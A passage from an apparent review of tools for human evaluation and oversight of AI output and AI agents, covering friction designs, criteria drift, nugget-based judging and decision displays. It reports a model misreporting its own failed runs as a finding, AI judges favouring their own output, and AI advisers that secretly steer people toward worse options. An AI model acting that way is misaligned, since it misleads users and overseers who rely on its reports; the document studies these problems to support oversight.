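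The claim of 96% accuracy also gave physicians a good reason to defer. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 89% of cases, so it makes sense for the physician to switch to its answer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 25% of disagreements. The physicians had no feedback showing which situation they were in.

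### When friction should work

The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Evaluators | With friction | AI's answer shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ingredient to remove | Public | 27% | 8% |
| Final judgement in a criminal case | Public | 43% | 37% |
| X-ray findings on which experts usually agree | Veterinary radiologists | 66% | 62% |
| Heart sounds, last block | Physicians and final-year students | 52% | 65% |

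Only the meal experiment showed a clear benefit. Its participants could catch the AI's mistake by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph and seeing that, say, the potatoes were missing. The AI gave the physicians a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", with no reason they could check, so more time only let them replay the recording.

Friction can make people form their own view and notice when it differs from the AI's. To settle the disagreement, they need something else, such as a source, a visible step in the AI's reasoning or a test they can run. Another experiment, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), fits this explanation. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation, and even less likely when shown the complete solution. The same paper cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients'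 risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on them.

The criminal cases are harder to explain in this way. The witness statements were clear enough for two-thirds of people to reach the right judgement alone, but many of them still deferred to the AI. So being able to detect an error may not be enough if the AI seems authoritative. The explanation is plausible, but these experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and none varied people's ability to detect errors while keeping the friction the same.

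A designer can still act on it with little effort. When the evaluator's first answer differs from the AI's, the tool can show the evidence on the disputed point before it shows a verdict, for instance in an evidence-only display. The organisation should also keep the first answer, because in both the criminal cases and the heart-sound study, people's first answers were better than their final ones when the AI was unreliable. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first and use the AI as a second opinion, and that a human auditor or committee should examine any disagreement.

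Physicians' first answers can also reveal a fault in the AI that no individual physician notices. If physicians are right 75% of the time alone, they should agree with a 90% accurate AI in about 70% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, agreement should fall to 55%. One physician with ten cases could easily miss that change, but a hospital that compares hundreds of first answers with the AI's would probably see it. Final answers alone would hide much of the drop, because some physicians would have changed theirs to match the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such faults.

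### The objection from convenience

Users often dislike friction, and a company that adds it may lose them to a competitor with an easier product. Buçinca and colleagues accept that people may resist forcing designs. The veterinary radiologists who judged first spent about as long on each X-ray as the others, but they rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while the others rated it 4.2. Users are also poor judges of which friction helps. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the question about changing a step more helpful, although the question about assumptions did more to reduce over-reliance.

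The objection is strongest for consumer products, where people can switch to another product. An employer can choose the tool and pay for the extra time, but still has to decide whether that time is well spent. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study checked about 25 sentences an hour. A 30-second wait on every sentence would cut that to about 21 if they did nothing useful while waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. This would save time, but it would miss the AI's confident errors, as routing by confidence does. The tool should therefore also prompt evaluators to answer first on a random sample of the other cases.

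Warnings require even less effort from users. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But Jain and colleagues' raters read several warnings and still did badly when they saw the assistant's wrong verdict with its reasoning, so warnings alone are not enough.

The cost-benefit account suggests that making checking easier is a more attractive option than making acceptance harder. In the last maze experiment, people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept fewer credits to also see its route. They were willing to give up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, and the highlighted route was also the one that reduced over-reliance.

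## Setting criteria and judging quality

Careful evaluators will agree on whether a route through a maze crosses a wall, but they may disagree about the quality of a summary or a research plan because they want different things from it. An evaluator may also not know what they want until they have read a few examples. A tool for judging quality therefore has to help people work out the standard as well as apply it.

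### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem it calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The researchers watched nine practitioners who build products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the output of a model that had picked up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence.

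Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they graded outputs. They added criteria when they saw kinds of failure they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two practitioners began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

All nine practitioners also had a rule against hashtags, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the hash symbol. Someone writing the rule in advance could easily put "no hashtags" without noticing that it can be read both ways.

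Some of this drift is learning, and some may be a lowered standard. The two who moved from "all" to "most" may have decided that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have got used to what the model produces. The study can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to a developer comparing two models, because a standard that loosens halfway through favours the model graded later.

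Requiring people to grade consistently doesn't solve the problem. One practitioner twice rejected outputs they thought were acceptable to match their earlier grades, so those grades reflected a standard they no longer held. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess outputs after changing their criteria. Recording the reason for each change would also help others judge whether the standard had improved or slipped.

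The researchers suspect that criteria never fully settle, because new outputs keep raising new questions. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it.

### How EvalGen works

The practitioners were using EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built to develop criteria and automatic checks together. It works in six steps:

1. The developer chooses whether to have an AI suggest criteria, write them unaided, or grade at least five outputs first.
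2. If the developer wants suggestions, GPT-4 reads the instructions given to the original model and proposes criteria in plain language. The developer can edit, delete or add to them, and decides whether ordinary code or an AI judge should check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes several versions of each check, and the tool runs them on all the outputs.
4. While this happens, the developer marks outputs "good" or "bad". The tool chooses which output to show next, partly by estimating which ones are likely to be poor.
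5. For each criterion, the tool keeps the version of the check that best matches the developer's grades.
6. A report card shows how well the checks match those grades. The developer can then run the checks on every output and start again if the results look wrong.

The match depends on two rates. Coverage, *C*, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject. The false failure rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake. EvalGen combines them as

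alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

which is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and spare most good ones.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses the criteria automatically. They ran one test on summaries of medical conversations and another on product descriptions.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
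|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs rejected | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

With criteria chosen by people, EvalGen produced fewer checks than SPADE in both tests and better checks for the product descriptions. SPADE included some unnecessary checks, such as one for neutral tone. But the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so the criteria came from people who already knew what they would reject. Neither tool was reliable enough to use without human oversight. In the medical test, the checks missed about 18 of the 27 bad outputs.

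Current models would probably write better code than GPT-4 did, but some mismatches would remain. The two practitioners who disagreed about Nike received the same check, which searched for the hash symbol and matched only one person's grades. A more capable model would still need information about whose grades the check should match.

The practitioners averaged 3.8 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the checks matched their grades, with answers from 1 to 6. But eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. Both people who graded first found it helpful, and one person who had not graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before starting. Three had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind while giving a single grade. A single grade also gives the tool little information, because a "bad" grade doesn't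 identify which criterion the output failed.

### Criteria that experts write and AI applies

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a design in which experts write the criteria and an AI judge applies them. The AI isn't allowed to suggest criteria, because people who see a machine's proposal first may simply approve it. Each criterion is a "nugget", one piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid.

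The expert first reads answers from several AI systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden. In Dietz's example, about the avocado trade, the expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and types a note that crime rose with the fruit's popularity. The expert also marks each nugget as "must have", "should have" or "avoid".

The AI helps only at this point, by turning the passage and the note into a question that an AI judge can apply to any answer. In this example, the question asks how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the question and preview the answers that would match it, each with a quotation and a grade from 1 (on the topic only) to 5 (fully covered). If no answer matches, the wording may be too narrow, and if every answer matches, the nugget can't separate good answers from poor ones.

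The AI judge then checks every answer against every nugget, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking. For example, a "must have" nugget might be worth 2 points, a "should have" nugget 1, and an "avoid" nugget −2. Answer A contains two "must have" nuggets and scores 4. Answer B contains one "must have", three "should have" and one "avoid", and scores 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. A second expert who sees no harm in the "avoid" nugget would give B 5 points and prefer it. The two experts can then discuss that nugget instead of which answer feels better.

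Dietz calls this accountability, since every criterion can be traced to something a person highlighted, wrote, categorised or edited. A developer can reuse the nuggets on new systems, and anyone who disputes a score can look up the nugget and the quotation behind it. But a record of who wrote a criterion doesn't make it a good one. Creating criteria this way also takes expert time, and experts who work from a set of answers may overlook something that all the answers left out, which an AI could suggest if the design allowed it.

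That ban may be stricter than necessary. The EvalGen practitioners liked the AI's suggestions, though their approval doesn't show that the suggestions were complete. A tool could ask experts for their own criteria first, then offer an AI's additions and record which ones the experts accept. The experts would still decide on every criterion, although some criteria would come from the AI.

Dietz also expects the preview to prevent criteria drift by exposing badly worded nuggets early. It should help with wording, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that appears only in later answers. In the final inspection, experts check whether the ranking agrees with their impression of the systems. If they adjust the weights until it does, they are only using the nuggets to justify an opinion they already had.

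Dietz presents a working prototype but no user tests, so it's unclear how long the method takes or whether two experts working separately would write nuggets that rank systems in the same order.

### Comparing outputs side by side

Evaluators can also judge quality without written criteria. The interface shows two outputs for the same request, and the evaluator picks the better one. Many people find this easier than scoring each output out of ten, and it avoids the problem that one person's 7 is another person's 5.

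Developers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the two outputs' scores. If evaluators prefer A three times out of four, A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Reward models commonly learn from human comparisons in this way.

The scores reflect everything that influenced evaluators' choices, including factors unrelated to quality. Suppose a preference for length adds 0.4 to the longer answer's score. If two answers are equally good, the longer one will win about 60% of the time. If the shorter one is better by 0.3, it will still win only about 48% of the time, and more comparisons will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

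People can have this bias too, like the reward models mentioned earlier. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the length of peer reviews strongly influenced people's judgments of their quality.

Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that language models asked to choose the best of several answers can also be consistently biased by the order of the answers. A developer can run an AI judge twice, swapping the two answers the second time, and count a tie if it picks a different answer. This would double the work for human evaluators, so an easier precaution is to place the answers in random order. Over many comparisons, neither system then benefits from its position, but any single choice may still be wrong.

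Style is harder to correct for, because good style is sometimes part of what people want. Dietz warns that an AI judge may reward an answer for sounding like a language model's writing, whether or not it meets the reader's need. A confident tone or neat formatting could similarly influence a hurried person. Asking evaluators which answer is more accurate, more complete and easier to read would at least show what drove their choice, though this again requires criteria.

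A comparison also can't show whether the better output is good enough, since one of two unusable reports will always win.

### AI feedback on peer reviews

An assistant can also help evaluators express their judgement without trying to change it. Thakkar and colleagues tried this at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Reviewers score each submitted paper and write comments for its authors, who often complain that the comments are too vague to act on.

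The assistant read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a language model drafted feedback, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. The feedback also had to pass automatic quality tests. About an hour after posting a review, the reviewer received three or four suggestions on average and could ignore them all. The authors and other reviewers never saw the suggestions.

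In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The assistant pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The assistant was not meant to add new criticisms.

The researchers assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to receive none. Of the first group, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the other 3,521 were already well written, and the rest had feedback that failed the quality tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. These groups aren't quite equivalent, because the assistant skipped the best reviews. But even if nobody had revised any of the skipped reviews, the rate for the whole feedback group would have been 22.4%, so the feedback clearly prompted many revisions.

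| | No feedback | Assigned to feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |

The 80-word increase highlighted in the paper's summary applies only to reviewers who revised after receiving feedback. They may have been more diligent to begin with, so the 14-word difference between the randomised groups is the better measure of the average effect.

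The evidence on quality is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the result shows the effect of feedback on reviewers who take it seriously. The revised reviews were probably also longer, and the paper cites a bias towards long reviews that could explain some of the preference.

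The assistant mostly asked reviewers to be more specific. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the passage in the paper that proved it. A reviewer could therefore follow its advice and still write a criticism that was clear, detailed and polite but mistaken.

The feedback had no detectable effect on acceptance rates. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, runs from −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Changes in reviewers' average scores before the authors replied also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The designers would have hoped for this, since the tool was meant to improve the comments and leave the decision to people, but it also means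 that the study provides no evidence of better decisions.

### Who should own the criteria

An organisation could avoid much of this work by letting an AI write and apply the criteria, but one risk is that AI systems may favour their own output. Shankar and colleagues describe a paper claiming that GPT-4 could ace MIT's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

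Newer models still seem to be biased toward their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

AI systems can also misjudge what matters in a piece of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If the same model wrote the marking scheme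 for such reports, it might well award points for that finding.

However, Epoch's results depend on its own standard, which may reflect its staff's preferences. The staff preferred a simple chart by an Epoch designer to a crowded one by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Many readers would agree, but part of that judgement is house style. An organisation is entitled to a house style, which is a good reason for people to set the criteria, but this doesn't show that their taste is correct in general.

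The strongest objection is that human graders are unreliable too. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about 25% of papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, this would mean that each rejected half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that chose a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%.

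Some inconsistency is random, and more graders can reduce it. If each grader independently picks the better of two reports 65% of the time, a majority of nine will pick it about 83% of the time. Nine runs of an AI judge do not help in the same way if every run favours the AI's own report. People also share biases, such as a liking for long reviews, and extra graders won't remove those.

Human inconsistency is a better reason to let AI apply criteria than to let it choose them. Dietz accepts that experts get tired, contradict themselves and miss details, and so gives the repetitive matching to the AI. The criteria can still vary between experts. An organisation can measure this by having two experts write criteria separately for the same outputs and comparing the resulting rankings. If the rankings differ, the experts may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. An AI judge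 that scored every output consistently would only hide the disagreement.

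## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Good criteria help only if the evaluator can see what needs judging. Evaluators often cannot see this when reviewing the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks and makes choices along the way. People usually describe what they want in a sentence or two. The agent fills in whatever the request left open, and the finished output may not mention these choices.

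*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the aquarium's website and the budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the request as written, so checking it for errors didn't help. The teacher needed to know that the price depended on residency.

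Longer tasks contain many more of these choices. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. The agent's log should contain this information, but few people read it closely. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing it was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the logs illegible, and 11 of the 12 switched to other work while they waited. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result.

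People may believe that they make the important decisions even when they are following the agent's advice. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Hamamoto's summary in *An Introduction to Agent Engineering*, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These percentages don't measure how often people were following the agent's advice when they made their decisions.

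### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured that influence in a randomised trial for Anthropic. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate whether one thing causes another. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026).

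All 50 participants worked with Claude Code. The analysis involved four decisions about method and a final recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these five choices and the two options for each.

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare their changes over time |
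| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option each participant's agent would favour on each decision. According to a German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

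Both ways of weighting the farms were defensible, but the choice could change the answer. Suppose the service raises yields by 9% on small farms and 1% on large ones, and half the members are small farms that together grow 20% of the crop. Weighting every farm equally gives an average gain of 5%, which is enough for the board. Weighting farms by production gives 2.6%, which is not. Equal weights make sense if the board cares about its typical member, and production weights if it cares about total output.

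On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the agent agreed with them about half the time.

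Even people who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. 凤凰网 adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss modest differences.

The agent's preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make the recommendation it preferred, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions, which helped determine the estimate that participants compared with the board's target. Its preferences on the four decisions about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory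 and needs repeating, but it suggests that an expert can resist the agent's advice on the conclusion and still be led to a conclusion by its advice on method.

Afterwards, participants could usually recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may have thought about the arguments and agreed with them, but a manager who reads the justification can't tell how much the agent contributed. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

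KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but is unlikely to explain a 72-point difference.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, the coin flips assigned only the agent's preferences, and all 50 people in the trial had the agent. The analyses without AI were not part of that randomisation, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. Such differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap alone, but the gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much the agent helped.

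### Why this is different from over-reliance

Herdağdelen and colleagues varied the agent's view at random and measured how far people's choices moved with it. Neither option in this trial was wrong, so following the agent wasn't over-reliance in the usual sense, and measures that need a correct answer don't apply. Varying the agent's view also works on questions nobody can settle, which makes the method useful for amplified oversight.

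Participants may have had good reason to follow the agent. If two methods are equally defensible and the agent gives a good reason for one, accepting it saves time without making the analysis worse. The trial can't distinguish people who found the agent's arguments convincing from people who simply deferred to it. The cooperative was also fictional, so participants had less reason to insist on their own view than an analyst who knows the client and has to defend the result.

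The problem is clearer when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten teams study the same policy and would normally split evenly on how to weight the farms. If they all use a model that tends to weight by production, and follow it as often as these participants did, eight or nine of the teams will weight by production. Readers may take this agreement as independent support for the method when it mostly comes from one model's tendency. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that this kind of false consensus could make reviews of AI safety less independent. Analysts have tendencies too, but theirs vary from person to person.

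An agent could also favour an option that is worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options to 233 people making financial or emotional decisions. Participants became more likely to prefer those options, by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones, yet most still called the advisers helpful. This was over-reliance in the usual sense, because the researchers had designed one option to be the best. These advisers were deliberately deceptive, while the agent in the Anthropic trial argued honestly, but people's own accounts did not reveal the problem in either case.

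According to 凤凰网, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent either give the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view before giving its own. The trial tested neither remedy, but it gives some reason to doubt that asking first, a form of cognitive forcing, would be enough, since people often abandoned a side they had already taken. Presenting both cases seems more promising for decisions like these, where there are good arguments on each side.

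Turner suggests standing instructions that tell the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes almost no effort, but the agent can list only the choices it recognises as choices. An organisation could test any of these remedies by repeating the trial on a small scale, with its analysts' consent. It would randomly vary the agent's preference on a few open decisions and check whether the analysts follow it less often than before.

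Expertise may help more with catching outright errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test. Knowing why a solution is invalid gives an expert a reason to reject it, but that knowledge may help less in choosing between two valid methods. This could explain why experience made no reliable difference in the Anthropic trial.

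### Showing decisions while the agent works

Pu and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, built an assistant called Sidecar that reads an agent's work as it happens. It appears as a small chat window beside the agent's own. Below the chat, "decision cards" list choices the agent made that the user's prompt didn't specify. For example, if someone asks for an app to organise a shared meal, a card might show that the agent picked a formula for the number of dishes. Clicking the card shows the code. Other cards suggest ideas to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can discuss half-formed ideas with it without the agent acting on them.

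The researchers tested Sidecar with 16 people from a large technology company. Each person did one task with it and another without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web applications. The ratings below are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
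| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Sidecar kept people's attention on the task and, by their own account, widened the range of options they considered. The study did not measure whether they accepted fewer of the agent's choices, so it isn't direct evidence that they deferred to the agent less. Six participants said in interviews that they had noticed unwanted choices while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in to change it. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished interface.

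The agent took about as long with Sidecar (a median wait of 72 seconds) as without it (76 seconds). The main drawback was mental effort. One participant said that suggestions looking one step ahead were comfortable, but that following up on one while the next appeared created a loop of thinking ahead. A designer without a coding background saw cards about an algorithm when she wanted to know why the agent had chosen a font. Participants opened 45 of the 112 cards and suggestions and ignored most of the rest.

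Many participants also said that they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. This is reasonable if the cards contain the most important decisions, but a small, fast language model chooses what goes on them. An evaluator who reads only the cards will miss any decision that this model overlooks. The study also compared Sidecar only with having no assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the decision cards from the effect of having a chat window to think in. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

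### Showing the paths the agent did not take

A list of an agent's decisions doesn't show whether any of them affected the result. An analyst who learns that the agent excluded farms with missing records still doesn't know whether including those farms would change the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, propose showing what would have happened under other reasonable choices. They call such displays Agentic Path Maps. Their version is a grid in which each column is one complete analysis and each row is a possible choice, with the results running along the top from lowest to highest. Clicking on a choice shows the reason for it.

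The researchers tested the display with 48 novice analysts, who knew some statistics but not enough to build such a set of analyses themselves. Each considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Reasonable analyses of the same data gave answers ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, which the researchers chose because its result was the lowest or highest. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses. Participants gave their own estimate for each question before and after seeing the analyses.

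The main measure was the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 0, sees a result of 10 and then estimates 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely. For people who saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight using whichever extreme result the person had moved towards.

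| Effect of seeing several analyses | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | 0.15 to 0.41 lower |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer | 103 to 173 seconds longer |
| Difficulty of the material (nine-point scale) | 0.67 higher | 0.24 to 1.09 higher |
| Difficulty caused by the presentation (nine-point scale) | 0.41 higher | 0.01 to 0.80 higher |

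People's final estimates were also closer to the middle of the full set of results. This is good evidence that people use alternatives when they can see them. They seldom think of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model the agent could have used instead.

The size of the effect depends partly on the single analysis used for comparison, which was always an extreme one. Any other result on the screen would tend to pull people's estimates back towards the middle. In practice, an agent's first analysis will often be fairly typical, so seeing alternatives would change people's estimates less. Alternatives could still show how much the result depends on the method, but participants did not clearly learn this. The range of values they considered plausible hardly widened, even though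 the analyses on screen differed in the direction of the effect they found.

Showing nine analyses instead of three made no clear further difference, so three may be enough for the evaluator. But the three in this study were the lowest, middle and highest of the nine, and a designer can identify those only by running all nine. The shorter display therefore saves the evaluator's time but not computing. Human experts had also designed these alternatives. If an agent chose them, it might include weak ones or leave out the one that mattered.

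Seeing several alternatives can also make it easier to pick a convenient answer. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and two others worried about p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the one with the desired result). An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the whole grid of analyses with the report. In the Anthropic trial, four choices with two options each gave 16 possible analyses. A board that saw all 16 estimates would know whether its decision depended on the analyst's choices. Ten such choices would give 1,024 analyses, so a person or program would have to select which to show.

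### Workflow graphs

A path map works best when the result is a number that evaluators can compare. For a task such as sorting files or sending messages, seeing what the agent did may be more useful. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns the log of a finished task into a graph. Each box is a step, such as reading a file, and the arrows show how data passed between steps.

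Suppose an agent screens job applications and returns a ranked list of candidates. The graph of the agent's steps shows that it selected only PDF files, and the evaluator remembers that some people applied with Word documents. The evaluator could not have told from the list alone that these applicants were left out.

Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of agents review completed tasks, some with an error in the user's prompt and others with an error by the agent. With the graph, people understood the work better and detected more errors than with only the prompt. They also spent more of their effort examining the process, and found errors that were difficult or impossible to see in the output. Reviews succeeded mainly when people cross-checked several sources of evidence, such as by comparing a step in the graph with the files and the result. The graph alone has the same weakness as an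 explanation, since a step labelled "remove duplicates" may not have removed the right ones.

People can also reuse a checked graph, so the time they spend checking it may save work on later tasks. Participants found that editing the graph for a similar task was about as successful, fast and easy as editing the earlier prompt. Those who had used workflow software before tended to prefer editing the graph, especially for small changes.

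### Before, during or after the work

A person can influence an agent's choices before it starts, while it works or after it has finished. Agents that ask first are already common in programming. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes Plan Mode in the coding tool Cursor, where the agent asks questions and outlines a plan before it writes any code. None of the experiments above compared asking questions first with reviewing the work afterward, so designers have to choose between them mainly by how much effort each takes.

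Asking takes time for every question, while leaving a choice to the agent costs something only if the person would have objected. If *q* is the chance that they would object, *r* the cost of putting the choice right afterwards and *a* the cost of answering a question, it is worth asking when

q × r > a

Suppose a question takes 30 seconds to answer. The other figures below are also invented.

| Choice | Chance of objecting | Cost of correcting it later | Expected cost of not asking | Ask first? |
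|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in a chart | 30% | 1 minute | 18 seconds | No |
| Which farms to exclude | 10% | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Buying non-refundable tickets at the residents' price | 5% | The equivalent of 5 hours | 15 minutes | Yes |

The calculation assumes that the person will notice a bad choice later. If they might not, asking becomes more valuable, because leaving a mistake in the work can be much worse than having to correct it. The calculation also assumes that the agent recognizes it is making a choice, and an agent that takes residency for granted won't ask about it.

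People can't always answer in advance, either. Like the graders whose criteria drifted, they may discover what they want only after seeing some results. An analyst who has no view on how to weight the farms might form one after seeing that the two methods give 5% and 2.6%. An agent that asks too early could get a careless answer and then treat it as a firm instruction.

Interrupting the agent while it works can prevent later steps from building on a bad choice. But according to research by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, frequent requests for confirmation undo much of the benefit of automation, while waiting until the end lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to repair. Sidecar is a compromise because it shows decisions without stopping the agent. The person has to be there to see them, which is realistic for a wait of a minute or two but not for a task that runs overnight.

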